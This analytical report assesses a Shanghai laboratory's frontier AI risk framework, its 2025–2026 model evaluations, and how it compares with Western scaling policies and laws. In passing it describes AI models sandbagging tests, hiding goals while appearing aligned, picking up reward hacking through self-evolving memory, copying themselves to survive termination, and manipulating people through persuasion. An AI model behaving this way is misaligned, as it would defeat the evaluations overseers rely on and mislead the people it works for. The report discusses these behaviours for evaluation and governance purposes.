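The laboratory defines the danger as a model significantly shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue. It is especially concerned about hidden or unfair influence against the target's interests. In the test, a model tries to persuade a target and succeeds if the target's opinion changes significantly. Most of the 18 models were persuasive enough to fall in the yellow zone, so under the Framework their developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment.

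This test's weakness is that it counts opinion changes regardless of how the model causes them. Talking someone out of a conspiracy theory with accurate facts counts as a success, just as changing their mind with lies does, so some of the yellow results may reflect ordinary good argument. This is acceptable for an early warning, because a model that argues well honestly could probably also argue well dishonestly. But the test would be a poor basis for a red line, because crossing one means a halt.

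### What the July 2025 tests found

The laboratory tested models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and stopped adding models on 10 July 2025. They ranged in size from 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek's 685 billion. It also measured the models' general abilities, such as coding, reasoning and mathematics, to see whether more capable models were more dangerous.

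No model crossed a red line. The table gives the result for each of the seven areas.

| Area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security puzzles and autonomous attacks in test environments | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and troubleshooting of laboratory protocols | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing opinions through dialogue | Most yellow |
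| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI R&D | Hiding a different goal while appearing aligned | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by several AI agents working together | No zone |

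The laboratory assigned no zone to collusion because it treats collusion as a systemic risk, which can't be judged from a single model's capability. None of the seven areas belongs to the accident domain, so a model could be green throughout this table and still be unsafe to put in charge of part of a power grid.

The laboratory was uncertain about the risk in biology and chemistry, and said it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to say more. Evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a green rating hard to defend, at least for the strongest models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting laboratory work, and troubleshooting is one of the skills the Shanghai tests measure. A novice with a chatbot would not necessarily be able to make a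 weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill, but a yellow line is supposed to give a warning before anyone has proved the danger.

The laboratory describes its AI R&D test as checking whether a model appears aligned during development while secretly pursuing another objective. In version 1.5 it renamed the test "Deceptive Alignment Evaluation", which is a better description. This is worth testing, but it doesn't measure whether a model can do AI research on its own, so the green rating provides little reassurance about AI systems speeding up their own development.

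The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models, the opposite of what Zhou's AI-45° Law calls for. This decline may matter more than the absence of red results at the time of testing, because it suggests that later models could score lower still.

### What can a green result show?

Unless a model has already seen the answers, its test score is a lower limit on what it can do. A score above the yellow line therefore shows that the model has crossed it, but a model that scores below the line might still be capable of scoring above it. This makes yellow results more informative than green ones, which depend on how hard the testers tried.

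In the laboratory's own capability tests, scores depended heavily on a model's settings, and no single setting brought out the most a model could do. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b scored 76.7% with its reasoning mode on and 33.3% with it off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% and 30%. But on GAIA, a test of agents that use tools, Qwen-3-32b did better with reasoning off (33.9% against 26.1%).

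The laboratory reports Claude 4 Sonnet's general capability scores only with reasoning off. If it used the same setting in the risk tests, it may have underestimated one of the strongest models in the group. That would matter most for deception and self-replication, where only reasoning models reached the yellow zone.

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms during tests, could be rated green in every area that depends on ability. Evidence of sandbagging should therefore lower confidence in the same model's other green results. Finding no sandbagging is less informative, because a model might hide its abilities in one test and not in another.

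The green results look most doubtful for cyber offence. AISI found that models could complete only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 but began completing expert-level ones in 2025. The two organisations tested different models on different tasks, so both could be right. The disagreement could also come from where the laboratory set its yellow line, since a model can solve some expert tasks and still be unable to carry out a whole attack.

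The laboratory calls its boundaries preliminary. Turning a scenario into a threshold takes judgement, and the organisation that ran the tests also helped to write the Framework and its thresholds. Other researchers have no settled alternative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a paper with contributors from Concordia AI, Oxford and MIT, argues that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus. Outsiders can reasonably use the zones to compare models given the same tests, but they have less reason to trust exactly where each boundary lies.

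### Version 1.5

The laboratory's February 2026 update to the report covered 13 models available by the end of January, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and several Chinese models. No model from the first report appears in the update, and many of the tests are new, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in results comes from the models.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* version 1.5 also puts less emphasis on the zones. The first report's overview table gives a zone for every area except collusion, but the new overview has no zone column. Neither the abstract nor the introduction states whether any model crossed a yellow or red line. Version 1.5 focuses on new experiments in five areas and on possible remedies.

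To test cyber offence, the laboratory added 17 complex scenarios to its PACEbench test, which now has 32 environments. On a separate set of security puzzles, models with stronger general reasoning did better. They solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors. This may be partly due to the software through which the models acted, and better agent software could remove that limit without any change to the model.

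In the proposed remedy, one AI team attacks a test system and another repairs it, over repeated rounds. The laboratory found that this made repairs succeed more often. Defenders would benefit most if they could do this before attackers had equally good models.

The laboratory tested how well ten new models could persuade other models and found that recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. A training method reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming general capabilities. The laboratory describes the method as reducing "persuasion vulnerabilities", which suggests that it makes the target model harder to persuade. This would help AI agents resist persuasion by other agents, but it wouldn't make a persuasive chatbot safer for people.

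The new deception experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The laboratory found that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty in other areas, and that reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty only slightly. One possible explanation is that the first few per cent of contamination causes most of the damage. If so, cutting contamination from 20% to 5% would help little, and developers would need to remove nearly all of it, which is difficult when data sets are too large for people to read.

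For uncontrolled AI R&D, the laboratory studied "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits as it adds to its own memory and tools. An agent may learn to collect rewards without doing the task properly, or reuse a tool that it never checked for safety. Both problems persisted, and the laboratory found that safety reminders in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection. This result is useful because reminders are probably the easiest safeguard to add. Tests before release can also miss these faults, since they develop later.

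The laboratory also followed agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, while they used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It concluded that these interactions "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". The agents could still change after longer use.

The self-replication tests now include a setting with scarce resources and a persistent threat of termination, to see whether a model copies itself to survive. This comes closer to testing what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. AISI likewise cautions that even a perfect score on its own replication test wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in practice or would try to. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the best models were fairly good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto other machines and stay there.

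Version 1.5 has no new experiments on biological and chemical risks. This is its most serious gap, since the laboratory said in July 2025 that the area needed deeper work.

### The July 2026 conference and newer models

No newer version of the Framework or the risk report seems to have been released at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. Sina (2026) reported that a forum there on 19 July released five AI safety results, covering technical tools, grading standards, emergency plans and an overview of the industry. Guan Jiahao (2026), reporting for the Economic Information Daily, named three Concordia AI releases at the forum: version 2.0 of its risk monitoring platform, a database of more than 200 safety benchmarks, and a draft report on emergency response. The grading standards could be relevant to the Framework, but nothing public connects them. In June, AI45Lab's list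 of publications had nothing newer than version 1.5.

These results are becoming outdated quickly. In version 1.5, the laboratory cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability doubles about every seven months. If that rate held, those tasks would have become about 2.7 times as long in the ten months from the end of January to early December 2026. Length matters because difficulty with long planning limited the models in the cyber tests. Developers have released stronger models since then, and a green rating for GPT-5.2 or an earlier model is not evidence that its successors would be rated green.

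Concordia AI's monitoring platform is more current and covers more than 80 models from 16 companies. It monitors risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest risk index had risen over the past year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control, though the GPT and Claude families stayed consistently low. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That threshold may not be one of the Framework's lines, and some of the rise could come from changes in the new version of the platform. Even so, the announcement is a good reason to retest current models before relying on the laboratory's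 green ratings.

Retesting models alone may not be enough. At the July conference, Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, told Guan that an agent's safety depends on its data, tools, permissions and business processes as well as its model, and that a fault in any of them can set off a chain of failures. E-T-C analysis can already include these factors as part of the deployment environment. But the first report assigns zones to models, even though the same model can be fairly safe in a chat window and much more dangerous with access to a bank's systems.

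## How does the Framework compare with Western responsible scaling policies?

The Framework most closely resembles responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to add safeguards, or stop, when their own models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy that September. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework late that year, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

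Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then rules. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. One threshold in later versions was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such rules are attractive because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does.

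At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). "Western" is a loose label for the group, since Naver is South Korean and G42 is Emirati. The Shanghai researchers knew of these policies, since Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their yellow line should "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's.

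### What the company policies now commit to

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. According to its public change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and risk reports that quantify the danger from all its deployed models. The latest version appears to be 3.4, from July (Anthropic, 2026).

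Anthropic's duty to pause development seems weaker than it was. Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has stated that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, which implies that it might think a pause wise in such cases.

The thresholds have also become harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

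OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. This version, released in April 2025, is looser than the previous one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

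OpenAI also moved the risk of political manipulation out of its Preparedness Framework and into its terms of service. But in May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) that has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. The document shows how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

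Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, automated machine learning research and misalignment, where a model's goals diverge from its developers'. The company promised to update the framework at least once a year, so version 3.0 may no longer be the latest.

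### What outsiders have said about the Framework

There seems to be no detailed independent comparison of the Framework with Western companies' policies, and the organizations that track such policies mostly leave the Framework out.

The twelve policies METR lists do not include the Framework. METR doesn't seem to give a formal rule for inclusion, but it defines these policies as protocols that leading AI companies adopt, and its current index is headed *Published company policies*. The Framework doesn't meet that definition because it is advice to developers in general. Its absence is therefore not a judgment on its quality, and METR says that listing a document isn't an endorsement either. The laboratory does build models, though, and a policy that covered those models might well qualify.

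The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in a November 2025 table. It listed none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Analysts of Chinese policy have paid more attention to the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has a confusingly similar name. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing official concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The Shanghai Framework is consistent with both findings, but neither article assesses it.

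The favourable claims come from people with a stake in the work. Concordia AI, which describes the Framework as China's first comprehensive one, co-wrote it. According to Zhou's Tsinghua page for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, international AI safety institutions have adopted the report, but the page doesn't name them.

### The texts side by side

The laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of the Framework in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the Framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote this companion, which keeps the Framework's six stages and its red and yellow lines.

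The table is this report's own interpretation of the documents, and others might classify some entries differently. Its entries for the Framework are based on the 2025 risk report and on Tse and colleagues' description of version 2.0.

| Point | The Framework | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | The company that wrote it |
| What triggers action | Crossing a yellow or red line | Reaching a capability threshold |
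| How it defines thresholds | Harmful outcomes, and scenarios that could lead to them | Mostly what a model could do, or help someone do |
| Risks covered | Misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risk | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research; some add manipulation or misalignment |
| Duty to pause | Halt development, release or both in the red zone | OpenAI withholds deployment until safeguards suffice; Anthropic stresses its freedom to pause |
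| Who checks | The developer's own committees and review boards | Mostly internal bodies; Anthropic has a procedure for outside review |
| What follows a breach | Nothing, unless a developer has promised to comply | Internal reporting and public criticism, plus legal duties in some places |

The Framework differs less from Western policies in the risks it covers than its four broad domains suggest. The red lines that Tse and colleagues list from version 2.0 cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. None covers accidents or systemic risk, so developers who follow the Framework should consider those dangers, but no red line would stop a release because of them.

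The companion departs further from the Western approach on thresholds. It considers deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, then adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't. This is sensible in principle, since danger depends on defences. But Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor, so a developer under pressure to release a model could easily reach the answer it wants. A capability threshold is cruder, but easier for an outsider to check.

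The Framework's rule on pausing is stricter on paper than Anthropic's current approach, but it isn't unusual among company policies. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. In practice, the Framework and OpenAI's policy share a weakness, because both let the developer decide when it has reduced the danger enough to go ahead.

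Anthropic has the most developed checks of the three companies. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request outside review of the risk reports and to approve or reject the reviewers. Staff can report suspected breaches through a separate channel. By comparison, the governance section of Framework 2.0 focuses on a developer's internal processes.

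Anthropic also provides a rare example of how a developer responds after breaching its own policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal, extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and began to track the gaps in its testing. A company isn't under much constraint if it can extend its own deadline after missing it. But because outsiders knew what Anthropic had promised, they could judge its response, which they can't do with guidance that no developer has promised to follow.

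### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has made the company policies less voluntary. It requires large frontier developers to publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. They must describe their thresholds and their use of outside assessors, and review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

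A large developer that ignores its published framework can therefore break the law. The developer still chooses much of what the framework contains, so it can weaken a rule as long as it explains why. GovAI traces California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to the company policies, which suggests that voluntary policies can shape laws. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), how California implements its act will matter for AI governance around the world.

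China has no close equivalent among its recent measures. It revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article commits the government to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring and oversight. It does not appear to require developers to publish thresholds or halt a dangerous model.

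TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, is more detailed, with categories of risk, proposed countermeasures and an appendix on managing AI agents. Its preface warns that self-improving AI systems could develop beyond human prediction and control. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version as a "toolbox" rather than hard law, and version 3.0 keeps the same basic approach. In October 2026 Concordia AI was still reporting on experts' drafts of AI laws. A Chinese developer could probably ignore the Shanghai Framework without breaking any of these rules.

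### Can guidance that binds nobody count as a commitment?

Critics can argue that the Framework isn't comparable to a company's responsible scaling policy because it doesn't bind any developer. A developer whose model lands in the yellow zone can release it with no extra safeguards without breaking a promise. A company policy at least says who must act, and when the company weakens it, anyone can compare the old text with the new.

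Defenders of the Framework can reply that company policies are weak commitments too. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years and still called it voluntary when announcing version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). The policies also leave a lot to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a company should state the most risk it will accept as a probability and severity of harm, but many of the thresholds METR quotes depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful".

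A shared framework might also reach developers who would never write their own. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but in late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed them among the signatories that had not yet published a policy. If several such companies used the same framework, outsiders could also compare their results more easily than under a dozen separate policies.

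The critics currently have the stronger argument. The defenders are right that a company can rewrite its policy, but California's law has made "voluntary" a poor description of the policies it covers. It is reasonable to hope that a shared framework will spread, but there needs to be evidence that developers use the Framework, starting with the laboratory that helped write it.

There is little evidence that the laboratory tests its own Intern models against the Framework before release. Its two risk reports leave them out, though it may test them privately or report the results elsewhere. Applying the rules to itself could restrict its releases. Most models in the 2025 report reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and under the 2026 companion, a frontier open-weight model in that zone should get a restricted or staged release instead of a full one.

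The best sign of uptake by a company is that three staff at Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) are among the companion's eight contributors. They and Concordia AI address a problem with the original Framework's yellow-zone safeguards, which include identity checks on users and limits on a hosted model's inputs and outputs. A developer loses these controls once people can download the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower thresholds for open-weight models, and want developers to test what a well-resourced group could get a model to do by retraining it.

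Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 was also close to what the companion recommends for the yellow zone. Citing dual-use risks, the company first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then broadened access, and finally published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. But Tse and colleagues do not say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or whether the Framework influenced the decision, and the companion seems to contain no pledge by Z.AI to follow its recommendations for later models.
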